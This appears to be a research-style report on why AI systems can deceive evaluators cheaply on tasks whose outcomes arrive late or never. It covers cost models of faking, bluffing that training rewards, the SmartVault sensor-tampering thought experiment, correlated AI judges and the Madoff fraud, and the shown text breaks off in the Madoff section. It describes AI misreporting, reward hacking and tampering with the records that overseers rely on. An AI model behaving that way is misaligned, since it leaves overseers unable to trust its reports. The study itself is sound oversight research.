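# When outcomes come late or never: why AI systems can deceive cheaply on work that cannot be checked

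## Why late or missing outcomes make a convincing report cheap

AI systems now produce judgements, such as research conclusions, strategic recommendations, long-range plans and estimates of whether a future system will be safe. An *evaluator*, who may be a person or another AI model, usually assesses such a report soon after it arrives. The *ground truth*, meaning the outcome or fact that would settle whether the report was correct, can take years to appear, and sometimes never does. Researchers in AI safety worry about this gap because an AI system can win approval by being right or by being convincing. When nobody can compare the report with the outcome, being convincing may take much less work than being right.

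Suppose a medical foundation asks an AI system which of two approaches to a disease, A or B, it should fund for the next twenty years. The system reads the literature, runs some analyses and recommends A. The board finds the report persuasive and commits the money. Whether anybody can find out if the report was right depends on which statement in it one picks:

- **Truth within days.** The report gives an effect size from a re-analysis of public data. A statistician can rerun the analysis this week.
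- **Truth after years.** The report predicts that A will lead to a working treatment. This is *delayed ground truth*: the outcome will arrive, but only after the board has accepted the report and spent the money.
- **Truth never.** The report ranks A above B. The foundation did not fund B, so nobody will observe what twenty years of B would have produced. This is *absent ground truth*.

The board cares most about the ranking, because that is what it asked for, but no outcome will show whether the ranking is right. Another funder might back B, but with different people and a different budget, so the result wouldn't show how B would have done under this board.

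Until the outcome is known, the board has to rely on a *proxy*, something it can measure today instead, such as an expert panel's score for the proposal. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested a proxy of this kind in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took language-processing research ideas that experts had already scored on paper, some from human researchers and some from an AI agent, and randomly assigned them to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, the overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas. The difference between the two drops is statistically significant, but with so few ideas, the difference between the final scores is not. Nothing in the study suggests that the agent misled anyone. The evaluators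 made a systematic mistake when they judged the ideas on paper, and uncovering it took about a hundred hours of skilled work per idea, even though the ideas had been deliberately scoped to fit into three months.

### Goals that trial and error cannot teach

Paul Christiano raised this concern in *What failure looks like* (2019), before today's AI systems existed. He starts from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method fails if the goal is to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether a message helped. Christiano expects machine learning to widen an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. In one example, which is close to the foundation's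 position, investors try to use their profits to change the world and end up among advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have. He grants that people will notice such failures and repair the proxy measures for a while, but he worries that the repair work will itself become too complex for unaided human reasoning.

In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) called a task "fuzzy" if no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule supplies an adequate training signal. Health advice is fuzzy, but Go is not, because its rules determine who won. A program can learn from wins and losses to play moves that top players might not even recognise as good. Cotra proposed studying fuzzy tasks in which a model knows more than some people but less than others, and helping the less knowledgeable group reach the experts' judgements, which serve as ground truth. No group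 of experts has the answers for a twenty-year research direction, and Cotra was unsure how anyone would verify a model that had surpassed every human in a fuzzy domain.

The meaning of "fuzzy" has since narrowed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau et al., 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. The second condition excludes tasks such as summarising a short article, which no algorithm can grade but a careful reader can. In this report, a *hard-to-check task* is one on which evaluators' judgement of correctness is systematically unreliable.

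### Errors, misreports and deception

If the foundation's AI system makes a statistical mistake and faithfully reports what it did, that is an *honest error*. If it ran three analyses and the report lists five, that is *misreporting*, which means that the report does not match the work, whatever the cause. *Deception* means producing false beliefs in an evaluator through output that the system chose, or that training favoured, because it has that effect. The word covers a system that writes "five" to impress the board. It also covers a system whose training repeatedly rewarded reports with longer lists of analyses because the evaluators liked them and never counted, even if the system does not think about the board at all.

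Some authors would reserve the word "deception" for deliberate cases. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another only if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other ends up with a false belief, and the deceiver does not share that belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention. It counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief at odds with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action can benefit the sender. The survey uses observable signs to separate deception from accidental fabrication: the false signal becomes more frequent as the rewards for it grow, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver does. A single invented citation that happens to please a user fails these tests, but a habit of inventing citations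 wherever users reward them could pass.

Showing that a system lied deliberately requires evidence of what it knew. The benchmark KnownLieBench, from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), gets this evidence by questioning a customer-service agent twice. The first question is neutral and establishes that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to. The second comes with an incentive to deny that entitlement. If the agent answers correctly the first time and falsely the second, ignorance does not explain the false answer. The method needs a fact that the agent can know, and nobody has such a fact about A and B. But logs can show what work the system did, such as whether it ran three analyses or five. On hard-to-check tasks, it is therefore usually much easier to show that a system misreported its work than that it misrepresented its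 opinion.

Training could favour false reports even if nobody wants them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward then tracks what evaluators like, which matches what is correct only so far as they can tell. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recalls a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked to the human raters as if it were grasping. Nobody would call this lying, but the behaviour survived training because it fooled the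 raters. The paper also suggests, as a hypothetical, that a system rewarded for novel scientific findings might get the highest reward by falsifying its data.

### What a fake costs

A small model makes the argument exact. An agent has to deliver a report. Honest work costs it $c_h$ and succeeds with probability $q$. A fake costs $c_f$ and, for now, always convinces. Approval pays $R$. With probability $p$ somebody discovers the fake in time for the discovery to matter, and this *exposure* costs the agent $L$. Faking pays when

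$$R - c_f - pL > qR - c_h,$$

which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{(1-q)R + (c_h - c_f)}{L}.$$

The numerator adds the two advantages of faking: it wins approval in the cases where honest work would have failed, worth $(1-q)R$, and it saves effort, worth $c_h - c_f$. Suppose $R = 100$, $c_h = 60$, $q = 0.5$, $c_f = 5$ and $L = 200$. Honest work yields $50 - 60 = -10$ on average, a fake yields $95 - 200p$, and faking is the better choice whenever $p$ is below $105/200 = 0.525$. An evaluator who catches half of all fakes, and imposes a loss of twice the reward for approval on each one caught, would still not deter faking. If $L$ were below 105, even certain detection would not deter it.

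Honest work loses 10 on average here, so if the agent can decline the job and get 0, it will decline rather than fake once $p$ passes 0.475. The risk of exposure alone therefore deters fakes without producing any honest reports. The foundation could also pay for honest failures by approving reports that say "we could not tell A from B". That in effect sets $q$ to 1, which makes honest work worth 40 and lowers the threshold for $p$ to 0.275. But a "we could not tell" report also takes little work to fake, so the evaluator now has to distinguish real failures from pretended ones.

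Time enters through $p$. Suppose exposure arrives at a steady rate of $h$ per year, and only exposure within a window of $T$ years costs the agent anything. Then

$$p = 1 - e^{-hT}.$$

| Rate of exposure $h$ (per year) | Window $T$ (years) | $p$ | Payoff of faking | Payoff of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | −95 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 76 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.86 | −78 | −10 |
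| 0 | any | 0 | 95 | −10 |

With a window of one year, honesty does better than faking at $h = 3$ and much worse at $h = 0.1$. The two break even at a rate of about 0.74 a year, or an average wait of about sixteen months. Only the product $hT$ matters, so at $h = 0.1$ an agent does better to be honest if it stays answerable for more than about seven and a half years, as it would over a twenty-year period. A steady rate suits leaks, audits and attempts at replication. It makes early exposure look too likely in the foundation's case, where the outcome adds almost nothing to the chance of exposure for most of two decades and then arrives all at once. For the comparison with B, the outcome never adds anything, and any exposure must come from someone who examines the work itself.

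In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) uses the cyclist Lance Armstrong to show how hard it is to tell good behaviour from the appearance of it. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row, and investigators established his doping more than five years after the last win. Karnofsky mentions randomised audits as one countermeasure. On a sample of questions, the evaluators try much harder than usual to find the right answer, and they punish wrong answers, especially those they would otherwise have believed. In the model, rare audits can work if the penalty is large enough. Multiplying $L$ by ten lowers the threshold from 0.525 to about 0.05, so catching one fake in nineteen would be enough. But an audit has to find the right answer. Extra effort will find it for a re-analysis of public data. For A against B, the auditors have more time than the board had, but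 the outcome is still missing. Additional reviewers who see the same evidence may all make the same mistake, a difficulty that comes up again with the guarded vault.

### Penalties that arrive after training

Armstrong could still lose his titles when he was found out. A late discovery doesn't affect a trained model in the same way, because the reward that shapes the model has to arrive during the training run. If a training run includes the foundation's task, an evaluator scores the recommendation within hours or days, and the algorithm adjusts the model. A discovery five years later cannot change that adjustment. By then the developer has replaced the model several times, since successors follow within months. For the model in training, $T$ is roughly the length of the run and $L$ is whatever number somebody enters before the run ends, so the twenty-year outcome contributes nothing to $p$.

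Late exposure can still have an effect. The developer may lose customers or face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to pay for better evaluation next time. It may also train the next model on the cases that came to light. Ngo and colleagues warn that this training penalises only the misbehaviour somebody caught, so the next model may learn which kinds go unnoticed. They assume, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins. Continual training would lengthen $T$, but someone would still have to trace a bad outcome back to one report among a great many. A model that thinks ahead might also avoid faking a report for fear of exposure in ten years, if it cared about anything that far off. The shopping adviser experiment, described later, varies the timing directly by collecting ratings before or after the purchase.

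*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested almost the same inequality on real training runs. In one task, a language model sees a Python function and answers either that it is correct, which no test can confirm, or that it is buggy, with an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm. Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff, and it always earns a reward $b$. Finding the bug earns $r$, but only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability $q$ ($p$ in the paper). The training algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average for the same question, so to a first approximation it favours bluffing when $b > qr$ and honesty when $b < qr$. This is the cost model with effort and the chance of exposure both set to zero. If the two rewards are equal, training favours bluffing whenever counterexamples sometimes fail.

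They ran seven conditions, covering a logic puzzle with several variants, code with two models, and school mathematics, where answering "I don't know" earned the guaranteed reward. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with at most 20% honest answers. No run that started with the ratio above 1 collapsed. Below 1, the result depended on whether the model got better at the honest task in time. On one version of the puzzle, both runs at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed. In all four runs at 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered, because practice raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87 and brought the ratio above 1. When a lottery with the same average reward replaced the checker, every run that started below 1 collapsed. Increasing the reward for honesty also had a limit, since at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

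In their last experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training, so that it could read off the true answer to the puzzle. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly, so training had changed what the models reported without erasing the distinction internally. This is good evidence that training favoured misreporting, but it leaves open whether the models had anything that should be called intention. The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and Bottman and Oblomkov say that open-ended tasks remain untested. The remedy that worked also gives extra reward for an honest answer that comes with proof, which hard-to-check tasks such as recommending A over B do not provide.

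### Where the model can fail

The arithmetic above assumes an agent that responds to reward, and a trained model may do so only loosely. Developers can hardly train on outcomes that take twenty years, so they may instead train on short tasks with reliable answers and hope that the habits carry over. If those tasks reward correctness, honest effort might carry over to the long tasks and the arithmetic would not apply, but if they reward apparent success, the pursuit of apparent success might carry over instead. The evidence on current systems is informal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that AI systems "seem to barely try at all on very hard-to-check tasks", especially conceptual and writing tasks. He thinks the causes are partly separate from the pursuit of apparent success that he sees elsewhere. This is one experienced user's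 impression, and a system that seems to barely try might instead lack the skill.

It also assumes that the fake convinces. If only half of all fakes won approval, the threshold in the worked example would fall from 0.525 to 0.275. In a field with demanding readers, a convincing fake may take most of the work of an honest report, so $c_f$ comes close to $c_h$ and faking saves little. Faking would still be attractive where it could win approval that honest work would not, as in the runs of Bottman and Oblomkov, where effort carried no penalty.

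The argument also assumes that honest work takes a lot of effort and may fail. With $c_h = 10$ and $q = 0.95$, faking is the better choice only below $p = 0.05$, so a little checking is enough to deter it. Stronger models may well bring many tasks into this range, since they do honest work with less effort and succeed more often, but they also write more convincing reports. It is unclear that $q$ rises much for the foundation's question, because an honest answer is limited partly by evidence that does not exist yet, and an honest system would have to tell that to a board that wanted a recommendation.

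## The guarded vault: what additional sensors and reviewers can and cannot show

A board that doubts a report can ask more people to check it, but how much this helps depends on what the checkers can look at. A thought experiment about a diamond shows when additional checks work well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond from thieves. The owner watches the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. The system includes a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show next, given the images so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate these forecasts, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions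 whose forecast has a high predicted rating.

People can follow some of these plans step by step, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the forecast images. A plan that keeps the thieves out leads to a picture of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that leaves a fake there or interferes with the camera. The search ranks plans by the picture, so if leaving a fake is easier than protecting the diamond, it may well select that plan. That would be deception even without any intention to fool people, because the search selects the plan for the impression the picture makes on them. This is a thought experiment, not evidence that any real system behaves this way.

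### Why more sensors help with a diamond

The owner could install more cameras, put a scale under the pedestal or send in a guard. With a scale in place, a plan has to fool both it and the camera, and a trick that changes the image does not change the weight. The model from the previous section shows how quickly the difficulty grows as sensors are added. We keep its values: approval adds 100 to the payoff, honest work subtracts 60 and succeeds half the time, and exposure subtracts 200. We also assume that each attempt to fool a sensor subtracts 10 and carries an independent 20% chance of exposure.

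| Sensors | Cost of faking | Chance of exposure | Payoff of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.36 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.49 | −28 |
| 3, all stored on one computer that the system can alter | 10 | 0.20 | 50 |

Honest work yields −10 however many sensors there are, so faking does better than honest work with two sensors and worse with three. If all the readings pass through one computer, altering the record there falsifies every reading with the effort of faking one, so adding sensors makes no difference.

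Christiano, Cotra and Xu favour using many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. The approach may fail against more capable systems, and they are looking for training methods that work even in the worst case. They also think it would be dangerous and unstable if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard. They count a person who visits the vault as one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

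A later ARC essay, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, considers whether people could make tampering harder than the intended task. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. Reviewers could reject any plan whose record might conceivably be the result of tampering, so they would not need an infallible alarm. But a "reading" may in practice be whatever ends up in a stored dataset, and a system that controlled the storage would control the readings from every sensor. The essay also calls it "really scary" if the most capable systems refrain from tampering only because the defenders are physically stronger. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* adds that a system might work out where the owner has placed hidden sensors. It also warns that an experiment an AI proposes as a test for tampering could itself do the tampering.

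Asking the system directly would avoid this contest. The predictor has to represent a theft somehow to forecast that the camera will still show a diamond afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases they understand, and two different reporters would do equally well on those: a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the images. Their answers differ only where the images would fool a person, which is where the owner needs the truth. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

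In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on the problem within a year, but it is still open. Friedl and colleagues (2026) proposed a formal definition of it using causal influence diagrams. A solution would help less with the medical foundation's choice between approaches A and B than with the vault. The vault's predictor needs information about the diamond to forecast the images, but a system can recommend A without any information about how A will turn out. An honest reporter could reveal whether the system believes its recommendation, but not whether the recommendation is right.

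### When the fact lies in the future

A person who got inside the room could check whether the diamond was there, but nobody can inspect the result of twenty years of research before the research has happened. If the foundation's reviewers have only the report to go on, what they can find out is strictly limited, no matter how many of them there are.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, for example whether A is better than B. Let $R$ be the report (in the cost model, $R$ was the reward), and let $V = (V_1, \dots, V_n)$ be the verdicts of $n$ reviewers. The *mutual information* $I(Y;R)$ measures, in bits, how much the report reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and a report that always gave the right answer would remove all of it.

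Suppose the reviewers learn about $Y$ only through $R$. For somebody who already has the report, their verdicts then add nothing about the outcome, so $I(Y;V \mid R) = 0$. The information that the report and the verdicts carry together splits up in two ways:

$$I(Y;R) + I(Y;V \mid R) = I(Y;R,V) = I(Y;V) + I(Y;R \mid V).$$

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

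$$I(Y;V_1,\dots,V_n) \le I(Y;R).$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It holds for any number of reviewers, whatever their skill, and whether they work alone or discuss the report.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better approach and that today's evidence points to the better one 70% of the time.

| How the system decides what to recommend | Information about the outcome | Accuracy of the best guess from the report |
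|---|---|---|
| It follows the evidence | 0.119 bits | 70% |
| It follows the evidence half the time and otherwise recommends A | 0.039 bits | 60% |
| It always recommends A | 0 bits | 50% |

If the system always writes the same persuasive case for A, a thousand reviewers who rely on that report will do no better than chance. They may still agree with one another because they have all read the same report, and the board may mistake their agreement for evidence. Even an honest analysis of today's evidence can't exceed 70% accuracy in this example, so a board that wants to do better has to collect new evidence.

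Real reviewers usually know things that aren't in the report. A cancer researcher on the panel may have worked on A for years, and her verdict can reflect that knowledge. The inequality still limits what the report can add. If $K$ is what the reviewers knew beforehand, then $I(Y;V \mid K) \le I(Y;R \mid K)$, and the right-hand side is zero if the report would read the same whatever the truth. In that case, the board would have learned as much by asking her about A and B without showing her the report, and perhaps more, because a persuasive report can lead her to abandon a correct opinion.

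The inequality sets an upper limit, but panels can still learn a lot within it. Mutual information covers everything in the report, including what most readers miss. If a figure in the appendix contradicts the summary, a board of laypeople may overlook it, and each additional statistician makes it more likely that somebody notices. Reviewers can also question the system, in which case its answers become part of $R$. Christiano and colleagues mention a result from complexity theory that a weak questioner can verify much more by interrogating two sources that cannot communicate than by interrogating one, since each source has to give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked. Such questioning could reveal that the system ran three analyses and reported five, but not the future of A if the system has no information about it.

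### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose the report does contain useful information, but each judge sometimes misreads it. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a large panel. *Correlated checks* tend to fail together because they share a source, a method or a bias, so their mistakes cancel much less.

Let each judge's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair of judges have error correlation $r$. The average of $n$ such errors has variance

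$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr),$$

whereas the average over $m$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to panels of language models. With $r = 0.5$, ten judges count as $10/5.5 \approx 1.8$ independent ones. As $n$ grows, the effective number of judges approaches $1/r$, so a panel with this correlation never counts as more than two independent judges, however large it is.

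A different kind of check can reveal an error that repeating the same check never would. Testing for prime numbers gives an extreme example, which ARC uses to illustrate a different problem. The Fermat test picks a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ on division by $n$. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail after one or two choices of $a$, so each new choice looks like a fresh check. But 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$, passes for every $a$, so repeating the test never reveals that it isn't prime. The Rabin–Miller test looks for a number below $n$, other than 1 and $n-1$, whose square leaves the remainder 1 on division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, no such number exists. The number 67 meets this condition for 561, since $67^2 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, which proves that 561 is not prime.

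In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied how similar the mistakes of more than 350 models are. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks, according to Kohli's summary. With four options per question, models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and so more tempting to a good model.

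*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also adjusted for accuracy, but its measure counts agreement on correct answers and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. It too found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Its experiments on AI judges were large. Gemma 2 27B, for example, judged roughly 8,700 items from each of several dozen open models, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters.

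Three papers from 2026 estimate how useful whole panels of models are. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

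*SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's method to 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping. It found a correlation of 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer systems on pairs of responses in which a reference label marks one as better.

| Source | Judges | Task | Mean error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
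|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | Relation between two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | The same 9 models | Better of two responses | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | Shopping labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | Better of two responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |
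| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | Better of two responses | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using models from several developers does not make them independent. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, though they come from competing companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading and small open models was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel scores so well on independence.

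However, judges can be independent without being accurate. The small models that chose directly between two responses were right only about two thirds of the time, on a task where guessing is right half the time. Some of their independence is probably noise. Adding three judges that answer at random to the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 would lower the average correlation from 0.56 to 0.11. The formula would then count the panel as 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.4, even though random answers add no information. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their tests, the three leading models alone reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, and the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%.

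Wrong reference labels can also look like shared errors. Suppose three judges are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, but 3% of the labels are wrong. The judges will usually be marked wrong together on those labels. Their measured accuracy will be about 92%, close to that of the three leading models, and their measured correlation will be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their small models, but shared label errors matter more for judges that rarely make mistakes. Some of the 0.56 may therefore come from the labels. Kohli's comparison with people has a related weakness. It found that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the models, but it also used the human majority to define the right answer, so a mistake shared by most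 annotators never counted as an error.

Even with these doubts, treating ten similar models as ten independent reviewers would be hard to defend. The studies measure honest errors, mostly on material that nobody wrote to mislead the judges, and do not show that any model deceived anyone. A report that training has shaped to convince one model might well convince similar models too, so the models' errors could be more correlated on such reports than they were in the studies.

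Measuring $r$ is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing when the judges are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared mistakes from a small set of trusted examples, which works for shopping labels. For a choice such as A against B there is no trusted example to start from, and the correlation measured on easier questions may not hold. Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* the full panel did better than every individual judge. In Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel, but identifying that judge required an answer key. A board without an answer key may reasonably prefer a panel to a single model picked by guesswork.

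### Checks that read something other than the report

Both limits loosen if a check has its own source of information. Let $D$ be something other than the report, such as the raw data, a replication or a record that a third party holds. Then

$$I(Y;R,D) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;D \mid R),$$

and the last term is what the new source adds. It can be large even if the report is worthless. If the foundation's system always recommends A, a statistician who goes back to the trial data and follows the evidence raises the board's accuracy from 50% to 70% in the earlier example. A hundred further readers of the report would have left it at 50%. The researchers who carried out ideas for Si and colleagues, in the study from the previous section, provided a check of this kind, since each project produced results that the written proposal could not contain. Carrying out an idea takes far more work than reading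 about it, which helps to explain why evaluators so often settle for another reader.

*An additional check therefore adds information about a fact only to the extent that it uses evidence that depends on the fact, that the report does not already convey, and that the system could not easily have made up.* Several auditors who all read one firm's statements add little more than one auditor would, which matters in the case of Madoff's fund. The same is true of several pieces of safety evidence that all come from one AI system. Execution logs, which record what a research agent ran, can help check claims about the work as long as the agent cannot edit them, but they may contain no evidence about whether its conclusion is true.

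A new source can fail in the same way as the old one. Two replications that use the same flawed instrument have correlated errors, and the formula for judges applies to them too. A dataset that the system collected or cleaned is more like a second report than a second sensor. A record helps if an independent third party made it for other purposes before the report existed, but it loses much of its value if the system can choose which records the reviewers see.

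Some checks work without access to the outcome. The foundation could swap the figures for A and B in the data files and run the system again. If it recommends the approach labelled A both times, its recommendation does not depend on those figures, and the board can set the report aside without knowing which approach is better. If the system changes its answer, it may still be wrong, because the test only shows that the data influenced the report. To learn more about B, the board would have to pay for research. A two-year pilot would produce evidence that the report cannot, but the board would still have to rely on judgement for the other eighteen years.

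## Two human precedents: Madoff's fund and a retracted Alzheimer's paper

People were producing reports that their clients and colleagues could not check long before AI systems did. In two well-known cases that have since been exposed, an investment fund reported trades it never made, and a much-cited paper on Alzheimer's disease contained manipulated images. Both are famous partly because they went undetected for so long, so they don't show how common such cases are. They are useful because there is a record of which checks failed and, for the fund, of the work that went into the deception.

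### Statements without trades

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, ran a New York securities firm that also managed money for private clients and investment funds. From about 1992 he told most of them that he followed a strategy called "split-strike conversion". The firm supposedly bought a basket of large American stocks shortly before the market rose and sold it afterwards, using options to limit losses if the market fell. Client statements showed steady gains, and Madoff's target was 10 to 17% a year. None of the trades took place, according to the *Complaint* (2009) that the US securities regulator, the SEC, filed against Frank DiPascali, the employee who oversaw the scheme day to day. Madoff and DiPascali both pleaded guilty to criminal charges, so the deception was deliberate.

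The firm had been inventing trades since at least the 1980s. Clients' money went into a bank account, and withdrawals came out of the same account. This is a Ponzi scheme, in which earlier clients receive "profits" from later clients' deposits. A client could test the statements by asking for cash, but a payment only showed that the account held enough money that day. In 1992 the SEC took action against Avellino & Bienes, a firm that collected money for Madoff, and a court-appointed receiver demanded all of that money back. Madoff paid more than $300 million, and many of the investors then gave their money to him again, this time directly.

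Withdrawals seriously tested the scheme only when many clients wanted their money at once. In the summer of 2008 it held more than $5.5 billion in reserve. After the markets collapsed in September, clients withdrew more than $6 billion in three months, and only a few hundred million dollars remained in the days before Madoff confessed in December.

The clients' last statements added up to about $64 billion, while the money they had paid in and not withdrawn came to roughly $20 billion. The rest was invented profit that had compounded for years. At 12% a year, a deposit of $100,000 at the end of 1992 would have grown on paper to about $613,000 sixteen years later. In the summer of 2008, the reserve covered less than a tenth of what the clients believed they owned.

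### An outside check that nobody completed

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, according to its Inspector General in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). In that period, the agency examined Madoff's advisory business three times and investigated it twice. A 2005 complaint listed about thirty warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

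According to Kotz's consultants, the most critical step in such an inquiry is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. One obvious source was the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of who holds which American securities. Another was the NASD, which supervised securities firms and collected their trading data. SEC staff approached outside sources several times but never finished confirming the trades.

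| Inquiry | Outside evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Depository records | Staff got the records from Madoff, not from the depository |
| Examination, 2004 | Trading data from the NASD | Staff drafted a letter but did not send it, because reviewing the data would have taken too long |
| Examination, 2005 | Records of a bank that Madoff said he used to clear trades | The bank reported no transactions in his account, and nobody followed this up |
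| Investigation, 2006 | Options positions reported to the NASD | The NASD found none on the date in question, and staff took no further steps |

In 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his account number at the depository and thought it was "game over", Insurance Journal (2009) reported. He was astonished when the SEC did not follow up. The article also quotes a senior SEC examiner, who said people who run a Ponzi scheme are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records".

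Kotz's consultants later obtained the missing data and ran the comparison themselves. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports the results. Papers that Madoff's firm gave to one client fund listed the fund's holdings in fourteen large companies on 26 January 2005 as 35,682,300 shares. The depository's records for Madoff's entire firm showed 90,200 shares in those companies. On another client's statements, the trading volume for every stock and day in the sample was between two and twelve times what the whole firm had reported to NASDAQ.

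Even this comparison would not have been conclusive. Madoff claimed to trade in Europe, so foreign custodians might have held the shares, and the examiners would have had to ask them too. But the examiners would have had a specific discrepancy of almost 400 to 1 to investigate, whereas until then they had mostly relied on Madoff's own explanations.

Clients and their auditors could not have run this check, because only the SEC and a few market bodies had the data. Some private firms still concluded from the same warning signs that investing with Madoff was unwise. Employees at one firm that had money with him worked out that too few options contracts traded on the exchanges for his strategy, and that he could hardly have found private trading partners for such volumes. Their reasoning worked because it relied on market facts that Madoff could not forge.

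The five inquiries also made the statements more credible, though none of them confirmed a single trade with an outsider. Kotz found that the inquiries reassured investors who had doubts, and that Madoff mentioned them to people who hesitated.

### What the forgery cost

Madoff's scheme is a good test of whether long deceptions are hard to sustain, because the court documents describe in detail the work it took. Some people doubt that such deceptions are a serious worry, since each new lie has to fit the earlier ones and any facts that other people can look up, so honesty should eventually take less effort.

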